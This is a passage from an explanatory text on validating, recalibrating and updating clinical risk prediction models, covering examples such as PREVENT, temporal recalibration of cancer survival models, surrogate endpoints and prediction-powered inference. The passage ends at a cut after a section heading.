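If a model does badly at a new hospital, the hospital needs to know whether the model is faulty or the patients differ from those it was trained on. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by scoring how much each patient resembles the training data. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error tends to be larger for patients unlike those in the training data, so it indicates how unusual a patient is. Developers can share the trained autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing anyone's records.

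The researchers tested this on 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. Overall, 3.3% died within 30 days. For each hospital in turn, they trained a model on the other four and compared its Brier score at that hospital with its score on held-out patients from the four training hospitals. The score was worse at the excluded hospital in four of the five comparisons.

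Reweighting each hospital's patients to resemble the training patients shrank or eliminated the gap at three of the four hospitals, which suggests that the model was sound but the patients were different. At the fourth, much of the gap remained. Possible reasons include overfitting and a difference in P(Y|X).

In all five hospitals, the Brier score was much worse for unusual patients than for familiar ones. This gap may overstate the problem, because Brier scores depend on how common deaths are, and the unusual patients may have been sicker. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that a hospital could withhold predictions for very unusual patients, although there is no natural cut-off for "very unusual".

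A familiar record doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. A man with diabetes in the invented town with better diabetes care has the same record as one in the original town, so an autoencoder would classify his record as familiar, but his risk is half what the model predicts. A hospital can measure similarity on the day a patient arrives, but it can check P(Y|X) only after seeing outcomes, which took 30 days in the Dutch study.

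### Survival-time bounds at a new site

Some researchers predict a lower bound on each patient's survival time instead of a risk. One patient's bound might be 300 days, and the method is designed so that 90% of patients live at least as long as their own bound. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (Hong, 2026) tested such bounds using models that analyse images of tumour samples.

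The method starts with the time that each patient has a 90% chance of surviving past, according to the model. It then compares these times with actual survival in a separate calibration group and shortens them if too many patients died earlier. An extra step accounts for censoring. The guarantee requires the calibration patients and the new patients to come from the same population. With censored data, it is only approximate and also depends on assumptions about why patients leave the study.

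Hong calibrated the bounds on patients from one public cancer collection and applied them unchanged to patients from another.

| Cancer in the new collection | Patients | Estimated share who outlived their bound | Typical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 198 | 96% | 330 days |
| Lung | 199 | about 100% | 54 days |
| Uterus | 93 | about 100% | 226 days |

All three estimates are above the 90% target, but short bounds make a high percentage easy to achieve, since a bound of zero days would always be correct. The uterine cancer group also had only 10 deaths, while Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 events for an external validation. Hong treats the results as describing only this one transfer, because the two collections are different populations and the guarantee doesn't apply.

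The 90% also does not apply to every kind of patient. Within the original collection, Hong tried a version that adjusts the bounds separately for patients at low, middle and high predicted risk. With survival time divided into 16 intervals, it reached about 90% overall for both kidney and lung cancer, but only 74% for kidney cancer and 77% for lung cancer in the worst-performing risk group.

The method also limits every bound to a cut-off based on how long researchers could follow the calibration patients. By default, the cut-off is the median of those times. If the median is four years, no patient can get a bound longer than four years, however healthy she is. A ten-year bound would require a calibration group in which researchers could follow at least half the patients for ten years.

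## Recalibration with recent data

When a model's predicted risks no longer match actual outcomes, a statistician can often correct them without building a new model. Recalibration adjusts the level or spread of the predicted risks to fit newer or local outcomes, and keeps the ranking of people the same. It suits many of the models tested on later patients, because the models' rankings stayed accurate long after the predicted risks had become too high.

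The simplest correction adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the old risk, p′ is the new one, and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model predicts an average risk of 10% but only 7% of people have the event, the log-odds are −2.20 for the prediction and −2.59 for the outcome, so a is about −0.39. This multiplies everyone's odds by 0.68. A 20% risk becomes about 14.5%. The woman with a 12% risk moves to about 8.5%, below the 10% threshold for statins, although nothing about her has changed. Everyone stays in the same order of risk, so the AUC doesn't change.

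The shift of −0.39 is exact only if everyone starts with the same predicted risk. If the risks vary, the shift has to be slightly larger, and a statistician finds it by fitting a logistic regression in which a is the only unknown.

### From one number to all the weights

A shift can't help Predictor C from the invented group of 100 people, whose predicted total was right but whose risks were too extreme. The correction also has to change the spread:

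logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

For Predictor C, the best-fitting values are a = −0.84 and b = 0.50. They change its predicted risks of 1%, 6% and 38% to about 4%, 10% and 25%, the rates that occurred. The ranking stays the same as long as b is positive.

This result makes the correction look better than it is, because a and b were estimated from the same 100 people. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* used the formula to adapt a fall-prediction model for 32,410 patients aged 18 to 65. The researchers estimated a and b from all of those patients, so the predicted total was certain to match the observed total. An error could still show up only in the results for subgroups.

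Both corrections need nothing except the model's predictions and the outcomes, so they also work on a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Survival models, such as the one behind QRISK3, allow a third correction. They calculate a person's event rate at time t after entry like this:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the event rate for a reference person, and the weights determine how many times higher or lower someone else's rate is. If a reference person has a 95% chance of going ten years without a heart attack, and a man's rate is twice as high, his ten-year risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. If the 95% rises to 96.5% in newer data, his risk falls to 6.9% with the same weights. Because the baseline hazard can vary over time, re-estimating it can also capture a change at one stage of follow-up, such as a drop in deaths in the first year, but not later,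 after an operation becomes safer.

The most thorough correction is to refit all the weights.

| Correction | What the statistician re-estimates | Error it can repair | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | a | Everyone's odds are off by the same factor | None |
| Shift and spread | a and b | Risks are also too extreme or too modest | None |
| New baseline hazard | A curve covering the whole follow-up | Event rates have changed, perhaps more at some stages than others | None |
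| Full refit | Every weight, and the level or baseline | Some facts about people now matter more or less than before | Can change |

The Chicago arrest models needed a full refit, because having an immigrant parent had gone from lowering the predicted chance of arrest to raising it. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a shift is also unlikely to be enough when the original model came from a small sample, because that model is probably overfitted. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice that researchers should measure how a model performs on the new data before they change it, so that they know how wrong the original was.

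### Building a decade from a recent window

For a ten-year prediction, the usual way of re-estimating the baseline relies on people who joined at least ten years ago. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, proposed a way to use more recent evidence. Their method has two steps:

1. Estimate the weights from everyone in the data, however long ago they joined.
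2. Keep those weights fixed and re-estimate the baseline hazard using only what happened during a recent window, such as the last two years.

The second step works because the window contains people at every stage of follow-up. Someone who joined in January 2016 and had no event before 2025 was in her tenth year during 2025, so she helps estimate the event rate for year ten. Her first nine years don't count towards the baseline, because people who joined later provide newer evidence about those years. The table compares a window covering 2025 with a single group that joined in January 2016.

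| Stage of follow-up | When the 2016 group went through it | Who supplies it in the 2025 window |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2016 | People who joined in January 2025 |
| Year 2 | 2017 | People who joined in January 2024 |
| Year 5 | 2020 | People who joined in January 2021 |
| Year 10 | 2025 | People who joined in January 2016 |

The method then joins the ten stretches into one curve. Statisticians calculate life expectancy similarly, by combining one year's death rates at every age, so the rate for each age comes from different people.

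Suppose the chance of a heart attack in any one year was 1% in 2016 and fell by 4% each calendar year, ignoring ageing. The group that joined in 2016 would have a ten-year risk of 8.1%, while the 2025 window gives an estimate of 6.7%. For people joining in January 2026, the true risk is 5.4% if the decline continues and 6.7% if it stops. Using the 2025 window instead of the 2016 group's risk therefore removes about half of the error if the decline continues and all of it if the decline stops.

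Booth and colleagues found a similar improvement in real data. They used American cancer registries to predict deaths from colon cancer, developing the model on 48,861 patients diagnosed between 1996 and 2005 and recalibrating it with a window covering 2004 and 2005. They tested the predictions on 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006 and followed until 2015. About 33% of these patients died of the cancer within ten years, by the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The ordinary model predicted about 39% and the recalibrated one about 36%, which raised the O:E ratio from 0.86 to 0.91. The c-statistic was 0.788 for both.

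An older technique, period analysis, takes both the weights and the baseline from the window. It gave almost the same average prediction here, but it estimated the weights from only 2,900 deaths instead of 12,040, so their standard errors were about twice as large. Comparing the two sets of weights is still useful, because a large difference would suggest that the old weights no longer apply.

The researchers also built a model on much older data, from patients diagnosed between 1986 and 1995. Its predicted ten-year survival for the 2006 patients was 12 percentage points too low. Refitting the model on all the data from 1986 to 2005 reduced the gap to 8 points, and refitting it on data from 1996 to 2005 reduced it to 5. Keeping the old weights and re-estimating only the baseline from 2004 and 2005 data reduced it to less than 2. The weights had evidently changed little, and most of the error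 came from improved survival.

### Adding other causes of death

The 2020 method treated patients who died of other causes as if researchers had lost track of them. Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023), in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, extended it to competing events by fitting one model for deaths from colon cancer and another for deaths from other causes. They recalibrated the baseline of each model, then combined the two to estimate cumulative incidence. Recalibrating only one would leave the other out of date and distort the share of deaths from each cause.

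This time, the researchers used a random tenth of the registry patients diagnosed between 1995 and 2004 (4,683 people) to show how the method works with less data. The recalibration window was 2002 to 2004. The table shows by how many percentage points the predictions exceeded the observed risks among 5,504 patients diagnosed in 2005.

| Deaths | Ordinary model, 5 years | Recalibrated, 5 years | Ordinary model, 10 years | Recalibrated, 10 years |
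|---|---|---|---|---|
| From colon cancer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| From other causes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| From any cause | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The five-year predictions improved more because they were based on newer data. The death rates at five years came from patients diagnosed between 1997 and 2000, but only those diagnosed in 1995 had been followed long enough to provide the rates at ten. Using a recent window of data can't fix this completely, because the year-ten rate always comes from people who joined about a decade earlier, with whatever treatment they had at the start.

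A narrower window uses more recent data but contains fewer deaths. The full sample had 1,176 deaths from colon cancer, a three-year window had 399, and a one-year window had 134, only 45 of them among patients diagnosed within that year. A two-year window gave better calibration than the three-year one, but with more uncertainty. Keeping the weights fixed matters most for uncommon kinds of patient. Among patients aged 85 and over, period analysis predicted too few deaths from colon cancer, while temporal recalibration gave predictions closer to the observed risk.

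Colon cancer is a favourable example because survival had improved steadily and the weights were stable. The paper suggests that established British cancer scores could use the method without collecting new data.

### Adapting PREVENT to local patients

Recalibration can also adapt a national score to one place. The need for this varies even within the United States. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) reports that PREVENT was better calibrated than the older Pooled Cohort Equations among patients at Penn in Philadelphia, but worse at Mass General Brigham and at Mount Sinai in New York.

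A team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried a more flexible correction in *Tailoring Risk Prediction Models to Local Populations* (2024). They used the records of 95,326 New England patients without earlier cardiovascular disease, and counted heart attacks, strokes and related events from 2007 to 2016. They then trained XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to calculate a new risk from PREVENT's estimate and the patient's age and sex. They constrained the model so that it couldn't reverse known relationships between risk factors and disease.

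In a test group of 38,137 patients, the adapted model was better calibrated than both the original PREVENT and a version with traditional recalibration. The c-statistic changed by no more than about 0.01. The adapted model moved 11.5% of patients across a treatment threshold of 7.5%. The main calibration test can detect a mismatch between predicted and observed risks but doesn't measure its size, so it is hard to tell how much an individual's prediction improved. The test patients also came from the same period as the training patients. TechTarget's *ML helps tailor AHA-PREVENT risk stratification tool* reports that the team wants further validation before anyone uses the model in patient care.

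There was less to gain from recalibration at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, tested five-year predictions using records from 2014 to 2024. PREVENT already ranked patients well, with a c-statistic of 0.77 among those with complete records, and it underestimated risk only modestly. Local retraining and recalibration improved calibration slightly and barely affected the ranking. The researchers still advised health systems to check calibration in each subgroup, because it was worse in disadvantaged populations (AJMC, 2026).

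*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests each of the simple formulas on PREVENT. It uses data from 79,497 adults in China who joined a study in 2006 and 2007, most of whom were followed for the full ten years. PREVENT was accurate on average for women but underestimated men's risk, with an O:E ratio of 1.29. The researchers estimated the corrections from 60% of the participants and tested them on the rest.

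| PREVENT in men | O:E ratio | Calibration slope | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (all men) | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.685 |
| Shift (held-out men) | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.686 |
| Shift and spread (held-out men) | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.686 |

As expected, the shift corrected most of the error in the average but did not change the slope, which the second correction fixed. The remaining 6% gap may come from how the researchers handled deaths from other causes. They fitted the corrections to the raw proportion of men who had an event, but checked them against Kaplan-Meier estimates, which are higher than that proportion when some men die of other causes.

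Recalibrating PREVENT produced no significant gain in net benefit, a measure that weighs correct decisions to treat against unnecessary ones. Recalibration did help with the Pooled Cohort Equations in men and a Chinese score in women, both of which initially had larger errors. All of these corrections are based on data from a decade that ended in about 2017. A hospital can base a correction on its own patients, but if it waits for their full ten-year outcomes, the correction will no longer be recent.

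### How often to update

QRISK's developers update it every year, whereas EuroSCORE's replacement came 13 years after the original. Jenkins and colleagues compare such discrete updates, between which the model stays fixed, with continuous updating, which changes the model as data on new patients arrive. Continuous updating responds faster, but it needs a steady supply of outcome data, and a patient whose health is stable could get a different risk estimate each time she checks. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* explains that most methods wait for a batch of new data because an update based on only a few people can make a model unstable and less accurate.

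Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) measured this problem using American lung transplants in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They built a model to predict death within a year of transplant, using patients from 2007–09, of whom 17.8% died. They applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. They then tried updating it every quarter using only that quarter's patients, about 456 people with 60 deaths.

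| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Shift and spread | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |

Sixty deaths were enough to estimate one or two numbers but not fifteen. The slope of 0.02 means that almost all of the spread in the refitted model's predictions was noise. When each quarterly refit used the latest two years of patients, the slope rose to 0.76 and the Brier score matched that of the simple corrections. (The AUC varies slightly even with a shift because it pools patients from different quarters, who received different shifts.)

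The study also had outcomes sooner than a hospital would. The researchers updated the model with patients from one quarter and tested it on patients from the next, but a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn whether the first group had survived. For a ten-year score, the wait is ten years unless the statistician uses a window. Events also accumulate slowly. A clinic with 10,000 patients and an average ten-year risk of 7% has about 70 events a year, roughly as many as among one quarter's lung transplant patients. It could reasonably estimate a shift each year, but not a full set of weights.

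Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, used simulations to compare regular updates with a single one. When the event rate changed steadily, quarterly updates kept the predictions better calibrated overall than a single update. When nothing changed, updating made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone. A Bayesian method did well in most of the simulations. It starts from the current weights and adjusts them using new data, so a small batch of data changes them less than a full refit would.

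A hospital can also wait for evidence of drift before it updates a model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for hospital patients with COVID-19. After every 500 new patients, the system checked its predictions for the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. Adjusting both the level and spread of the predictions worked well, and adjusting the level alone worked almost as well. Such frequent checks were possible because outcomes were known after only 28 days.

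### When recalibration does harm

Recalibration assumes that the coming years will resemble the recent ones, and it can fail badly when they don't. Using records of one million British adults, Tanner and colleagues built a model of death from COVID-19 during the first wave in early 2020 and later recalibrated it on data from August to October, when deaths were low. For the winter wave that followed, the recalibrated risks were far too low, with a calibration intercept of 3.16 (0 is ideal), compared with 0.56 for the original model. Refitted models did much better that winter, probably because they could use local infection rates, which recalibration can't add. In the next quarter, though, the original model had the best intercept.

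Heart disease changes more slowly than a pandemic, but it has more time to change over a ten-year forecast. A developer can extend the recent trend instead of assuming it stops, as Pate and colleagues did with the English decline in cardiovascular disease. Booth and colleagues point out that this relies more on extrapolation.

The cause of an error also matters. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a model of cancer recurrence that fits Hospital A but not Hospital B, because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, recalibrating the model to Hospital B's old records would make it inaccurate after the change, when the original model would have been accurate. They also describe a real model of prostate cancer risk built from a trial that recorded every patient's family history. Ordinary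 clinics may note only the more serious cases, so a family history in a clinic's records implies a higher risk than one in the trial's, and shifting everyone's prediction wouldn't correct this difference.

Finding the cause can take expertise and data that a small hospital doesn't have, and the authors accept that even a partial explanation helps. In the meantime, a hospital that knows its predictions are twice as high as they should be has to give patients a number. Shifting the predictions is a reasonable stopgap if the same error appears across age groups and in both sexes, and if nobody expects hospital practice to change soon.

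Treatment creates a more serious problem, because recalibration can lower a patient's predicted risk to reflect the benefit of a drug, and doctors use that prediction to decide who needs the drug. Suppose the average risk fell from 10% to 7% because many patients started statins after their risk was assessed. The shift of −0.39 would then reduce the woman's 12% to 8.5%, and her doctor might not offer her the drug that caused the fall. Pate and colleagues warn against including a trend in the predictions if statins are driving it. They adjusted for statins started during follow-up before concluding that these explained little of the English decline. However, according to *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, PREVENT's developers didn't fully account for statin use during follow-up.

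Every update also restarts the ten-year wait for a full test, and a score updated every year will have gone through nine more versions by the time that test is complete. Jenkins and colleagues therefore propose testing the updating system instead of each version. Booth and colleagues did this in their colon cancer studies, which applied a fixed procedure to old data and compared its predictions with what happened over the next ten years. A developer with enough records could do the same for every January from 2006 to 2016. But the eleven ten-year test periods would overlap and include many of the same changes in treatment, so they would provide much less evidence than eleven separate decades.

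## Early outcomes and surrogate measures

Researchers can start testing an updated model before its ten years are up. Some of the people who receive a prediction in December 2026 will have a heart attack in 2027 or 2028, and many more will have new blood tests. Both provide some evidence about the model.

How much researchers learn from the early heart attacks depends on what the model predicted. Suppose its risk curve for the woman with a 12% ten-year risk is at 1% after one year and 5% after five. Researchers can compare those figures with the share of people like her who have had a heart attack by the end of 2027 and 2031. They can also calculate a Brier score at each date and average the scores over the whole curve, as *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) does to compare survival models.

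A model that gives only a ten-year risk, such as 12%, makes no prediction for the first year, so researchers can't calibrate it against one year of outcomes. They can still check whether people with higher predicted risks have more of the early events. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* that many studies of patients' histories still test models only at fixed horizons. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned how a disease develops or is just using more facts about each patient.

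An early test must also account for people who leave the study. The usual method gives extra weight to those who stay. For example, if a quarter of similar people have left by year five, each one still under observation counts as one and a third people. This works if those who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If they didn't, the same data are compatible with many Brier scores, so *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) calculates a range instead of a single score.

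Short follow-up can also make a model look better than it is. In a five-year test, a woman who had a mammogram two years ago can count as a cancer case, but she can't yet count as someone who stayed healthy for five years. Nearly all the recent mammograms therefore belong to cases, so a model can score well by recognising recent images, without detecting signs of cancer. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) found AUCs inflated in this way in real mammography data. Testers can avoid the problem by scoring only horizons that everyone in the test had time to reach.

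### Misleading first years

Suppose a model predicts a constant risk of 1% a year, which adds up to 9.6% over ten years. The true risk also starts at 1% but falls each year to 95% of the previous year's level, perhaps because treatment is improving.

| Time since prediction | Predicted risk | Actual risk | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.98 |
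| 5 years | 4.9% | 4.4% | 0.91 |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 7.7% | 0.81 |

The model looks perfect after one year. After two years, a test on 10,000 people would find about 194 events, compared with the 199 the model predicted, but chance could easily move the count by 28 in either direction. After five years, the gap is 46 events, and a test of that size would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

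The opposite can happen when some people are already ill at the start. Imagine that 50 of the 10,000 have undiagnosed heart disease and have a heart attack in the first year, while everyone else has a steady yearly risk of 0.95%. About 145 people would have a heart attack in the first year, when the model predicted 100. A hospital that recalibrated the model on this result would raise its predictions by almost half, even though the original model correctly predicted the ten-year total of 956.

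People who are already ill can also make a model seem better at ranking people by risk than it is. If another model identifies those 50 people from symptoms in their records and gives everyone else the same risk, its AUC is 0.67 for the first year but only 0.53 for the full ten years. Ignoring the first year of outcomes, as the one-year forward tests of Delphi-2M did, removes most of these easy cases, but testers have to wait longer for results.

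### When one measurement can stand in for another

Researchers mostly use surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol, to judge treatments. For this, a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the late outcome. Grey hair predicts heart attacks but would be a poor surrogate for them, because dyeing it doesn't prevent them.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, now called the Prentice criterion. The surrogate has to carry the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. In symbols, with W for treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome:

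P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

If cholesterol met this condition for statins, two groups with the same cholesterol after a year would have the same risk of a heart attack from then on, whether or not they had taken a statin. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* explains how researchers test the condition in practice. They check that the treatment affects both the surrogate and the late outcome, that the two are correlated, and that the treatment's effect on the late outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

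The condition fails if the drug also affects the heart in some other way, for example by raising blood pressure. It can fail even if the drug works entirely through cholesterol, because exercise lowers cholesterol and also protects the heart in other ways. Among people with the same cholesterol after a year, those on the drug probably exercised less, since the drug accounts for part of their reduction. The treated people will therefore have more heart attacks than untreated people with the same cholesterol. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes like exercise can make a treatment's long-term effect look larger than it is.

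One documented success is in cancer of the upper throat. In a randomized trial, *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* found that survival without progression at two and three years met Prentice's criteria as a surrogate for overall survival at five. *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* compared a different set of treatments and got the same result at three years. It couldn't test the criteria at two years, because the treatments hadn't yet produced a clear difference in any of the early measures. The early and late measures are partly bound to agree, since "progression" includes death, and anyone who dies by year three is also dead at year five. The criteria also require that treatment have no remaining effect on overall survival once the surrogate is accounted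 for, and a non-significant remaining effect may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s showed the best-known failure of a surrogate measure. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress those beats. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs did suppress, and more of them died on two of the drugs than on placebo. Judged by heart recordings alone, the treatment would have appeared to work.

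Few surrogates are likely to account for a treatment's whole effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement that they do so "probably unrealistic", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use.

### The surrogate index

Several early measures together may carry more of the effect than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them using two sets of people. One set took part in a recent experiment and has only early measures so far. The other is older and has both early measures and late outcomes, but no record of who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

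1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's characteristics at the start.
2. Use it to give each person in the experiment a predicted late outcome, the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

This gives the right answer under three assumptions. The experiment must have assigned treatment at random, or as good as random given people's recorded characteristics. The early measures together must meet the Prentice criterion. And people with the same early measures and characteristics must have the same average late outcomes in both data sets.

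Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. They hid the long-term results for 5,445 people in Riverside and built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over nine years.

| Early results used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
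|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Projecting the 18-month effect forward unchanged would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure, while the index was close to it. But the index was much too low at three and nine months, and a government waiting for the results wouldn't have known that 18 months was long enough.

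The 18-month estimate was also accurate, even though one of its assumptions failed a test because people in Riverside had different late outcomes from people elsewhere with the same early measures. The Prentice criterion passed its test, but without assuming it, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The estimate therefore depended mostly on assumptions that nobody can test until the late outcomes arrive.

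Early effects usually point in the same direction as long-term effects, at least in online experiments. The 26 experts surveyed in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), most of them from online platforms, largely agreed that reversals are rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Two months is a short time, though. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait for some users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

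### From treatment effects to individual predictions

An accurate average effect doesn't establish that the prediction for any one person is good. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to testing individual predictions by using a surrogate index to decide which customers to target, then checking those decisions against 18 months of actual revenue. This tests whether the index helps choose among people, but not whether a person assigned a 12% risk actually has that risk.

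A surrogate index could replace the missing outcomes in a Brier score, but the score would then compare one prediction with another, and both could be wrong even if they matched.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, score individual predictions before outcomes arrive, though without surrogates. They consider a hospital that must choose between an old model and a new one before it knows what will happen to its own patients. Suppose that for a certain kind of patient, the old model predicts a 60% chance of surviving five years and the new one predicts 80%. The new model has the lower expected squared error if the true rate is above 70%, halfway between the two predictions. At another hospital, 75% of such patients survived. If the odds of survival at the first hospital are between 0.82 and 1.22 times those at the other,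 its survival rate is between 71% and 79%, so the new model is better for these patients.

The method adds up the best and worst cases over all patients, allows for sampling error, and recommends a model only if the whole range favours it. In three tests on old cancer data, each repeated with 100 different splits, it recommended the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of the splits and otherwise advised waiting. Its recommendations never contradicted the estimates from the later outcomes, but those estimates always favoured the new model, so the tests couldn't reveal a mistaken preference for it. The hospital also has to guess how far its odds might differ, and the better of two models may still be badly calibrated.

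*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistency requirement that developers can check without knowing any final outcomes. The risk a model predicts for a patient if she starts a blood-pressure drug should match, on average, the risk it predicts soon after she starts it, provided nothing else has changed. One common type of model fails because, when her blood pressure drops from 140 to 130, it lowers her predicted risk once for taking the drug and again for the lower reading. The researchers fixed this by continuing to use the reading from before treatment. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a model that always gave everyone a 12% risk would meet it.

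### Correcting many early results with a few final ones

Sometimes researchers know the final outcomes of a small group and only the early results of a much larger one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, combines the two. A model f predicts the final outcome Y from the information X that is available for everyone. With N people in the large group and n in the small one, the estimate of the average outcome is:

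θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the average prediction in the large group (the tilde marks its members). The second is the average prediction error in the small group, where researchers can measure it.

A hypothetical registry followed 100,000 people for five years and then lost track of them. It followed another 1,000, chosen at random from the same population, for the full ten years. The model assigns a risk of 100% to anyone who had a heart attack in the first five years and 6% to everyone else.

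| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack within five years | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Average prediction for ten years | 9.76% | 10.04% |
| Heart attack within ten years | unknown | 8.20% |

The predictions were 1.84 points too high in the small group, so the estimate is 9.76 − 1.84, or 7.92%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−Y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N)

Here σ²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the errors and σ²₍f₎ is the variance of the predictions. The margin is 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 from the small group alone. The improvement is this large because about half of the ten-year outcomes were already known at five years. If f used only facts known at the start and had an R² of 0.07, like Predictor A, the margin would shrink by only about 4%. The same method can estimate a Brier score, which is also an average, by using each person's squared error in place of Y.

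Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise than an estimate from the small group alone. A later version therefore multiplies f by a weight in both terms. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, with a suitable weight the predictions don't increase the variance, and a weight of zero removes them from the estimate.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared this version with the surrogate index in simulated experiments on 10,000 people, a fifth of whom had final outcomes. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true treatment effect.

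| Situation | Surrogate index | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate carries the whole effect | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% of the effect bypasses the surrogate | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% of the effect bypasses the surrogate | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| The effect grows over time, and only the earliest entrants have final outcomes | 0% | 56.8% |

When 20% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, a test designed to detect this problem found it in only 14% of the simulations. Prediction-powered inference still worked because the errors could be measured in a random fifth of the people. It failed in the last row because the people with final outcomes were no longer typical.

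Ten-year predictions usually resemble that last row, because only the earliest entrants have complete outcomes. Prediction-powered inference can fill in outcomes that a registry failed to collect, but not outcomes that won't occur until 2036.

### What early results can refute

The share of a group who have had a heart attack can only go up, so early results can show that a predicted ten-year risk is too low. If a model gives 1,000 people a ten-year risk of 6% and 90 of them have a heart attack within five years, the prediction is already wrong.

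A prediction that is too high is harder to refute early than one that is too low. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 12% ten-year risk of a heart attack, and only 20 have one in the first five years. For the prediction to be right, another 100 of the remaining 980 would need to have one in the next five years, about five times the earlier rate. Such an increase is implausible for most diseases, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the later years.

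A full risk curve is easier to refute than a single ten-year prediction because it can fail at any date, although a curve that is wrong in the first year may still be right at year ten. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks by lowering cholesterol and cholesterol doesn't fall, that explanation is wrong. But a drug that does lower cholesterol may still do harm in some other way.

No early result can confirm a ten-year risk without an assumption about the remaining years. Two models might both predict a 5% risk at five years, but one might predict 12% at ten years and the other 8%. Outcomes from the first five years would fit both equally well, even though their ten-year predictions fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for statins.

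## Predictions that change the outcome, and trials of advice

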